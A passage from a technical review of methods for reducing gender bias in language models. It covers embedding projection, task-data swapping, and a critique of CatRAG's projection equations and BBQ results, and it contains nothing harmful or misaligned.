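Part of the disagreement comes from the tasks. A classifier that predicts occupations is more accurate if it uses gender. Suppose, with invented figures, that 90% of nurses' biographies and 15% of surgeons' biographies are about women, and that the two jobs are equally common. If a biography is about a woman and its other details fit both jobs equally well, it is six times as likely to be a nurse's as a surgeon's. Training will therefore restore the association between gender and occupation if possible.

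SNLI rewards this less directly, because its labels describe the relation between two sentences, not an occupation. An edit to the embedding table may therefore last longer during fine-tuning on SNLI, which could explain why Dev and colleagues' edits survived fine-tuning when upstream changes in Steed and colleagues' study made so little difference. This is an inference, because none of these studies fine-tuned a model with a projected embedding table on biographies. Dev and colleagues did find smaller gaps on that task, but only when they used the edited embeddings as fixed vectors.

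The debiasing objective also affects whether fine-tuning restores bias. Jin and colleagues penalised a model for relying on group terms in the same kind of decision it would later make. They found that this reduced both the influence of those terms and the gradient of that influence, so early fine-tuning was less likely to restore it. Projecting the embedding table, by contrast, leaves the later layers' response to gender unchanged.

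The remaining difficulty is telling whether a model was debiased in the first place. Earlier studies had found that intrinsic and extrinsic measures often disagree. Tokpo, Delobelle and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can It Go?*, found that intrinsic measures also disagree with each other. They tested three upstream methods on BERT: Sent-debias, Kaneko and Bollegala's retraining method, and further pretraining on text with the gendered words swapped.

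| BERT | Association test (0 is best) | Fill-in-the-blank test (0 is best) | Stereotypes recovered by a classifier (0.5 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 1.675 | 1.301 | 0.78 |
| Kaneko and Bollegala's method | 0.260 | 1.650 | 0.62 |
| Sent-debias | 1.675 | 0.514 | 0.76 |
| Pretraining on swapped text | 1.148 | 0.409 | 0.75 |

The association test is a version of WEAT, while the fill-in-the-blank test compares the probabilities of words such as "he" and "she" in a sentence about an occupation. Kaneko and Bollegala's method was the best of the three on the association test but made the bias worse on the fill-in-the-blank test. Sent-debias had no effect on the association test but worked well on the other.

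For the last column, Tokpo and colleagues trained a classifier on gendered words such as "mother" and used it to predict the stereotypical gender of words such as "nurse". Sent-debias made the classifier much less confident, and its average distance from an even guess fell from 0.20 to 0.02. But it was still right 76% of the time, so a system trained on these vectors could recover nearly as much stereotypical information as before.

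This weakens one part of Steed and colleagues' case. They used the same kind of fill-in-the-blank test to show that Sent-debias had reduced upstream bias. Tokpo and colleagues argue that the test is unsuitable for Sent-debias because it mainly changes the vectors for gendered words and leaves the model's internal associations in place. If the bias was still there, we would expect it to appear after fine-tuning. The experiments with noise and without pretraining do not have this problem.

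More recent work on static vectors shows that debiasing can also have uneven effects when training cannot undo it. In *Debiasing Static Embeddings for Hate Speech Detection*, Sun, Kim and colleagues (2025) applied hard debiasing and a softer version of it to three sets of word vectors, then froze the vectors and trained a recurrent network to detect hate speech.

For word2vec, the softer edit weakened the association between neutral and gendered words, improving that score from 0.813 to 0.896 (1 is ideal), but it strengthened stereotyped analogies, raising that score from 0.147 to 0.212 (0 is ideal). Both edits significantly increased the rate at which the classifier missed hate speech aimed at women, which it had originally missed less often than hate speech aimed at men. No other change in which groups' abuse it missed was statistically significant. Training cannot have caused these results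 by erasing the edits, because the vectors stayed fixed during training.

### Changing the task data

The simplest remedy is to balance the data, for example by removing biographies until each occupation has as many women as men. Both Steed and colleagues and Baksi and colleagues found that this had almost no effect on pretrained models. After balancing, gender alone no longer helps predict occupation, but people's descriptions of women and men are unchanged, and the classifier can still treat them differently based on other words.

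Baksi and colleagues had more success by removing those other words. They searched for words whose BERT vectors were close to "he" or "she", checked the results by hand, and deleted the 75 closest from the biographies. After fine-tuning on the edited text, pretrained BERT had less bias for every occupation. They also calculated a gender direction in word2vec, as Bolukbasi and colleagues had done, and removed every word above a threshold along it. This worked about as well. The direction used to edit an embedding table can therefore also help find gendered language in the task data.

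A developer could also use the same direction before training to estimate how unbalanced a dataset is when it has no gender labels. Baksi and colleagues averaged the gender component of the words in each biography and classified the biography as male or female by the sign of the average, which was right 96% of the time.

Tokpo and colleagues compared two changes to the data, with and without upstream debiasing. Scrubbing deletes gendered words and names. Swapping adds a copy of each example with the gendered words and names exchanged, keeping the same label. They tested both on biographies of people in 14 occupations and on toxic comments.

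The table gives their results for BERT. The first measure for each task is the gap between men and women, in correct identifications for biographies and in false alarms for comments. The swap score is the average change in the model's prediction when the gendered words in a test example are swapped. Lower is better for all measures.

| Upstream debiasing | Task data | Biographies, gap | Biographies, swap score | Comments, gap | Comments, swap score |
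|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original | 0.135 | 0.051 | 0.118 | 0.116 |
| None | Scrubbed | 0.125 | 0.033 | 0.076 | 0.031 |
| None | Swapped | 0.122 | 0.008 | 0.065 | 0.010 |
| Kaneko and Bollegala's method | Original | 0.140 | 0.051 | 0.128 | 0.116 |
| Kaneko and Bollegala's method | Swapped | 0.122 | 0.008 | 0.049 | 0.010 |
| Sent-debias | Original | 0.132 | 0.007 | 0.108 | 0.069 |
| Sent-debias | Swapped | 0.121 | 0.003 | 0.045 | 0.006 |
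| Pretraining on swapped text | Original | 0.132 | 0.047 | 0.114 | 0.115 |
| Pretraining on swapped text | Swapped | 0.116 | 0.007 | 0.038 | 0.008 |

Upstream debiasing alone hardly changed the gaps on either task. Swapping the task data nearly halved the gap in false alarms and greatly reduced the swap scores. The swap scores are a somewhat easy test for this method because swapping trains the model on the same kind of pairs that the test uses.

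For biographies, the evidence that changing the data narrows the gap is weak. Tokpo and colleagues describe the improvement as significant, but the largest one, from 0.135 to 0.116, is smaller than the gaps' error margins of 0.02 to 0.03. A model may give almost the same answer when "he" becomes "she" and still recognise women's occupations less often, because women's biographies can differ from men's in ways that swapping gendered words does not change.

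Scrubbing can also leave ungrammatical sentences, and it made training unstable in some cases. On the toxicity task, ALBERT's accuracy on comments about women averaged 89% with the original data, 87% after swapping, and 79% after scrubbing, with large differences between runs.

Tokpo and colleagues recommend combining upstream debiasing with changes to the task data. Their BERT results partly support this, since the lowest gap on each task came from a combination. For biographies, it was pretraining on swapped text and swapping the task data. For comments, it was Kaneko and Bollegala's method with scrubbed task data, which gave a gap of 0.032, but that model's accuracy on comments about women averaged only 70%. With ALBERT, however, swapping only the task data gave a gap in false alarms of 0.029, and adding swapped pretraining raised it to 0.038. The paper also cites a study of abusive language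 detection by Park and colleagues, in which debiased static vectors and swapped task data worked best together in a recurrent network. Swapping the task data is therefore a reasonable addition for a developer who has already edited the embedding table, but none of these experiments tested that combination in a transformer.

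## Does the method work on current generative models?

*CatRAG* appears to be the only study that has projected the input embedding table of a recent generative model and then measured bias in its answers. It reports a large improvement, but its equations do not define a true projection, and it tested the model only on a bias benchmark. Many generative models also pose a problem that BERT's inference classifier does not, because they use the same table to supply the input vectors and to determine the next word.

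### When input and output use the same table

A generative model writes one token at a time. Its last layer produces a vector h, and the model gives every token in the vocabulary the score

h·e

where e is the token's row in an output table. The model then converts the scores into probabilities. A token whose score is higher by 1 is about 2.7 times as probable.

Some models have a separate output table, while others reuse the input table E and are said to have tied embeddings. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) lists BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 among the models with tied embeddings. Tying made no difference to Dev and colleagues' edits because their inference classifiers don't use the output scores.

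In a tied generative model, the same edit changes the scores directly. Suppose the rows for "he" and "she" are the made-up ones from the earlier example, v = (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the last layer produces h = (−0.4, −0.1, 1) after "The queen smiled because".

| Token | Row before | Score before | Row after | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| he | (3, 5, 1) | −0.7 | (−0.48, 0.36, 1) | 1.156 |
| she | (0, 1, 1) | 0.9 | (−0.48, 0.36, 1) | 1.156 |

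Before the edit, "she" is about five times as probable as "he". Afterwards the two are equally probable for any h, because their rows are the same. The model could no longer make "she" more probable for a queen or "he" more probable for a king. Hard debiasing and OSCaR avoid this particular loss because they leave the two rows distinct.

The effect on occupations is closer to what a developer wants. With P = I − vvᵀ, the score of an edited row is

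h·(Pe) = (Ph)·e

so the gender component of h no longer counts. After "She works as a", that component can no longer raise the score of "nurse" over "engineer", although other parts of h still can.

A developer can avoid changing the output layer by copying the table and editing only the input copy. Llama 3.2 1B has 128,256 tokens, each with a vector of 2,048 numbers, so the copy adds about 263 million parameters to a model with just over a billion.

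Tied embeddings are found mainly in smaller models. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 as tied, and DeepSeek-V3, OLMo 2 and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 as untied. Lopardo and colleagues found that Qwen3 models with up to 4 billion parameters have tied embeddings, while those with 8 billion or more do not.

Tying also affects what the table contains. Lopardo and colleagues compared tied and untied versions of OLMo-1B after fitting the best linear map between each pair of tables. The tied table had an average cosine similarity of 0.719 with the untied output table and 0.525 with the untied input table. A gender direction estimated from a tied table may therefore reflect how the model predicts "he" and "she" more than how its first layers use them. In the untied model, a token's input and output vectors had an average similarity of 0.012 without a fitted map, so a direction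 found in one table would not carry over to the other.

### An early attempt on GPT-2

In *Debiasing Pre-Trained Language Models via Efficient Fine-Tuning*, Gira, Zhang and Lee (2022) reduced bias in a generative model by training instead of projection. They froze all but selected parts of the smallest GPT-2 and trained those parts on 3,680 sentences from two bias datasets. One dataset describes professions with equal numbers of masculine and feminine pronouns. The other pairs stereotyped sentences with altered versions about a different group.

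They measured the result with StereoSet, a fill-in-the-blank test. Its stereotype score is the percentage of cases in which the model gives a stereotyped word a higher probability than an anti-stereotyped one, so 50 is ideal. Each figure below is an average over ten runs.

| Parts trained | Share of parameters | Stereotype score, overall | Stereotype score, gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 61.93 | 62.67 |
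| Layer normalisation | 0.03% | 61.24 | 60.07 |
| Layer normalisation and position embeddings | 0.66% | 61.04 | 60.34 |
| The same, plus word embeddings | 31.68% | 60.89 | 64.71 |
| Whole model | 100% | 61.41 | 61.47 |

The version that trained 0.66% of the parameters did best on a measure that combines stereotyping with language quality. It improved the score by less than one point, for a model that started about 12 points from the ideal.

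The fourth row is the most relevant to the embedding layer. When Gira and colleagues also trained the word embeddings, the gender score rose above that of the original model, even though the training text was meant to reduce bias. They do not explain why. GPT-2 uses the same weights for its input embeddings and its output layer, so training changed both, and either change could be responsible.

### How CatRAG chooses its projection

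*CatRAG*, published in March 2026, replaced the input embedding table of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model trained to follow instructions. The researchers left the other weights unchanged and did no fine-tuning.

Linear projection names a direction to delete. *CatRAG* instead names directions to keep and deletes the rest. It starts from two sets of anchor words, demographic terms such as "man" and "woman" and occupations such as "doctor" and "nurse", and averages the vectors of any word with several tokens. For each set it computes a scatter matrix, which records how far apart the words are in every direction:

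S = Σ (xᵢ − xⱼ)(xᵢ − xⱼ)ᵀ

where the sum runs over pairs of words in the set. Let S_D be the matrix for demographic terms and S_O the one for occupations. The method looks for directions u with a high value of

γ = uᵀS_O u / uᵀ(S_D + εI)u

where ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. Occupations differ a lot along such a direction and demographic terms differ little. The 256 best directions become the columns of a matrix U, and the new table is

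E′ = EP, with P = UUᵀ

The idea is sensible, since it tries to protect the differences between occupations while removing those between groups. The equations have two faults, however.

First, P = UUᵀ is not the orthogonal projector that the paper describes. It would be one only if the columns of U had length 1 and were perpendicular to each other. The paper's constraint is UᵀMU = I, where M = S_D + εI, so the columns have other lengths. In a two-dimensional example, let "man" and "woman" differ by (2, 0), let two occupations differ by (1, 1), and let ε be 0.01. The best direction is then about (0.025, 9.99). It is almost perpendicular to the gender difference, as intended, but its length is about 10, so P multiplies a vector along it by about 100. Applying P twice multiplies the vector by about 10,000, whereas applying a projector a second time changes nothing. In a Llama model, input vectors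 that large would far outweigh everything the layers add to them.

The standard repair is to make the columns orthonormal, or equivalently to use

P = U(UᵀU)⁻¹Uᵀ

The researchers' software may do this, but the published equations leave it out.

The second fault is that a few anchor words cannot determine 256 directions. The differences among n occupations span at most n − 1 dimensions, so with the four occupations that the paper gives as examples, only three directions can have a γ above zero. The other 253 tie at zero. A direction that separates men from women but not these four occupations would tie with one that separates neither. The formula as printed at least shrinks demographic directions, because the constraint gives them short columns. The repaired formula does not shrink them, so any demographic direction among the 256 would keep its full length. Choosing all 256 by their γ would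 take at least 257 occupation terms, and the paper does not give its full lists.

The edit also discards seven-eighths of the embedding dimensions, keeping 256 of the 2,048 listed in Llama 3.2 1B's configuration file on Hugging Face. Even 35 rounds of INLP remove at most 35 dimensions. If most of the 256 directions are arbitrary, a typical embedding keeps about an eighth of its squared length, or 35% of its length. The later layers would have to work with these vectors without retraining, so it is surprising that the model could still answer questions at all, let alone better.

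The same file lists the embeddings as tied, which is also the default in PyTorch's model-building function *llama3_2_1b*. *CatRAG* does not mention the output table. If the software overwrote the shared table, the projection also changed the score of every possible answer, and part of the reported effect came from the output table. If it replaced only the input table, it must have separated the two tables first.

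### What the BBQ results show

*CatRAG* tested the model on the Bias Benchmark for QA (BBQ), which offers three answers to each question. One fits a stereotype, one goes against it, and one says the answer is unknown. In an example from *I CAN DEBIAS* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), Daniel and Susan both get difficult mathematics questions at an engineering interview, and the model must say who is good at mathematics. The correct answer is "Can't answer" unless the text gives more information. In a second version, Daniel gets every question wrong and Susan gets the job, so the correct answer is Susan.

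The bias score is

(stereotyped answers − anti-stereotyped answers) / all answers

and 0 is ideal. On 1,000 questions about gender, averaged over three runs, the results were as follows.

| Version of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Accuracy | Bias score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 48.9% | 0.63 |
| Projection only | 70.5% | 0.15 |
| Retrieved documents only | 65.3% | 0.24 |
| Both | 81.2% | 0.01 |

Projection alone had a larger effect than the documents alone. The documents contained statements such as "A substantial fraction of nurses are men", and the prompt included an instruction to answer "Not enough information", which is often the correct answer, if the evidence was insufficient.

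The first row is doubtful. Its figures are identical to the averages over all four question categories tested, while another table in the paper gives 52.3% and 0.59 for the unedited model on gender. Against that baseline, projection raised accuracy by 18.2 points instead of 21.6, which is still a large gain.

Some of the questions must have had a definite answer, as in the second version of the interview. If "unknown" were always correct, a model with 48.9% accuracy would give a stereotyped or anti-stereotyped answer to 51.1% of questions, and its bias score could not exceed 0.511, but the score was 0.63. *CatRAG* does not report results separately for questions with a definite answer and questions where "unknown" is correct. A projection that made the model answer "unknown" more often would lower accuracy on the former and raise it on the latter, and the combined accuracy would hide the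 loss. Zhang and colleagues score the two separately for this reason. When they left questions with definite answers out of their training data, their models learned to refuse too often.

*CatRAG* does not include a test of general ability either. Zhang and colleagues show why one is needed. When they fine-tuned all of a model's parameters on BBQ, its accuracy there rose to nearly 100%, but its general performance fell to about 30%. *CatRAG* also lacks a control with 256 random directions, which would show whether the choice of directions mattered.

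The researchers also did not test whether the model still understood gendered words. Their objective brings "man" and "woman" closer together, so some loss is likely. Veloso and Schütze (2026), in *GKnow*, found a similar risk inside larger models. In Llama 3.1 8B, the parts that produce stereotyped gender answers ("the nurse") overlapped heavily with those that produce factual ones ("the sister"). Switching off the neurons most involved in stereotypes sharply reduced the model's ability to predict factual gender, yet scores on some bias benchmarks improved.

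The complete system also did well on Gemma 3 and on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, where accuracy on gender questions rose from 56.8% to 81.2%. But the researchers tested projection without documents only on the small Llama model. The result is promising but still needs replication with a correct projector, a retention test and a random control.

### Bias deeper in the network

Other work finds that generative models do much of their processing of stereotypes after the first layer. Islam, Borenstein and colleagues (2025), in *BiasGym*, studied both the embedding table and the later layers by planting a stereotype in the table and tracing it through the model. They added one new token for an unnamed country and trained only its input and output vectors on 500 short texts that expressed a stereotype, such as that the country's people are always late.

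This was enough to make Llama 3.2 3B's writing more stereotyped, raising the average strength of stereotypes in its text from 1.34 to 2.00 on a scale from 0 to 3. One token's vectors can therefore carry a stereotype that the existing layers can already express.

Islam and colleagues then looked for the attention heads (the parallel units within an attention step) that favoured the biased answer, and switched off up to 30 of them. Together with a prompt that asked the model to avoid stereotypes, this lowered the score for real countries to 0.38, compared with 0.62 for the prompt alone. In a separate test without the prompt, switching off 12 of the heads gave a score of 0.91, compared with 1.19 for 12 random heads. With 30 heads off, accuracy on MMLU, the broad knowledge test, fell from 61% to 56%.

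So the heads contribute, but by less than the headline figure. Most of these tests concern nationality, for which projection has worked poorly in contextual models. For gender, race and religion, the method also brought the StereoSet scores of two larger models close to 50.

Zhang and colleagues studied a different mechanism, the one that lets a model avoid a stereotyped answer. They compared cases where a model gave a biased answer with cases where it correctly declined to choose, and searched the attention weights for neurons that responded differently. Switching off these neurons, which made up less than 2% of the parameters, lowered accuracy on BBQ's unanswerable questions from 70.9% to 4.7% in Mistral 7B and from 76.4% to 2.7% in Llama 3.1 8B. Switching off random neurons reduced accuracy by about a tenth. Switching off the identified neurons also lowered scores on other tasks, by about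 a third on average.

Most of the neurons were in later layers. The search covered only attention weights, so it could not have found a contribution from the embedding table, but its results suggest that part of a modern model's fairness comes from late processing that detects when a question has no answer. Editing the table changes the input to that processing and could weaken the processing if the model relies on the gender cue to detect a stereotyped question, though nobody has tested this.

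*Beyond Hidden-Layer Manipulation* (2025) also points to the middle layers as important. It gave models a context that encouraged a stereotype and compared their preferences layer by layer. The preferences diverged most in layers 15 to 20 of Llama 3.1 8B and layers 12 to 15 of Qwen 2.5 7B. This kind of bias comes from the prompt as a whole, so no single row of the embedding table contains it.

### Adapting a model with prompts

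People often adapt a generative model by putting instructions or examples in the prompt, without further training. This leaves an edited embedding table unchanged, but the edit is useful only if bias in the pretrained model carries over to the prompted one.

Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Bias after Prompting*, found a close relationship. They used 3,160 sentences that mention two occupations and a pronoun, and asked models which person the pronoun referred to. For each of 40 occupations they calculated

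(how often the model chose it when the pronoun was male) − (how often when it was female)

They calculated scores first from the probabilities the model assigned to the two occupations, then from its answers to multiple-choice prompts. Across occupations, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.94 or higher in Llama 3 8B and 70B, Falcon 40B and Mistral 7B.

Earlier studies of fine-tuned models had mostly found weak correlations. Sivakumar and colleagues used the same measure before and after adaptation, which removes one possible reason for a mismatch. They also left the weights unchanged, so the model was less likely to depart from its original pattern.

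The amount of bias could still fall. In Llama 3 70B, the average size of the gap fell from 22.0% to 9.9% with a simple prompt, while the correlation was still 0.94. (The published results for prompting Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B without examples are identical in every column, so one set is probably a copying error.)

Examples in the prompt had much the same effect as task data in fine-tuning. With 100 examples, the average gap in Llama 3 8B was 30.6% if the examples followed stereotypes, 20.6% if they went against them and 18.3% if they were neutral. The correlation with the original pattern never fell below 0.90. Statements that reversed the stereotypes, such as that most flutists are men and most drummers are women, had a stronger effect, lowering the gap from 27.8% to 9.3% and the correlation to −0.47. With a similar prompt, Falcon's correlation was still 0.87.

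Sivakumar and colleagues conclude that developers should make the pretrained model fairer, which supports the aim of editing the embedding table before use. However, they state that their evidence is correlational. They did not edit any model, so they cannot say whether reducing the original bias at the first layer would reduce bias in the prompted answers.

### Instruction tuning and LoRA

No published study appears to have edited a generative model's input embedding table, trained the model further with LoRA or instruction tuning (training on examples of requests and good responses), and then measured bias. *CatRAG* edited a model that had already been instruction-tuned, so its results don't show whether instruction tuning would undo the edit.

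Evidence from unedited models suggests that this kind of training changes stereotypes only slightly. In Sivakumar and colleagues' tests, instruction tuning lowered the average gap from 40.9% to 34.1% in Mistral and from 30.9% to 29.5% in Falcon. The pattern across occupations hardly changed, with correlations of 0.99 and 0.98. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) covers more than 780 model versions saved at different stages of training. In OLMo 2 1B, bias rose most sharply within the first 7% of pretraining, then stayed fairly stable through instruction tuning and reinforcement learning.

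*Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) comes closest to testing whether debiasing survives fine-tuning. Debiasing weights trained on base versions of Llama and Mistral still reduced bias strongly when loaded into the instruction-tuned versions. But those versions had already been tuned when the weights were added, so the tuning could not have undone the debiasing.

An edited table might also behave differently from an unedited one. Training that has little reason to change an existing stereotype may have more reason to restore a missing distinction, especially if the table is tied. Suppose projection has made the rows for "he" and "she" identical, and the correct next word in a training example is "she". Let p be the probability that the model gives to each pronoun. In the simplest form of training, with step size η, the output side of the update adds η(1 − p)h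 to the row for "she" and subtracts ηph from the row for "he". The difference between them becomes

η(1 − p)h + ηph = ηh

A single example therefore separates the rows in the direction of h, the vector that came before "she". Such examples would restore valid information if they were about queens, but a stereotype if they called nurses "she". The row for "nurse" also moves towards h whenever "nurse" is the correct next word after a passage about a woman.

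In a tied model, the input table is also the output table, so it receives gradients directly from the output as well as those that pass back through the layers. Lopardo and colleagues found that the output gradients dominate updates to a tied table early in pretraining, but they did not study later training. In an untied model, the edited input table receives only the weaker gradients that pass back through the layers. LoRA usually leaves the table unchanged in both cases.
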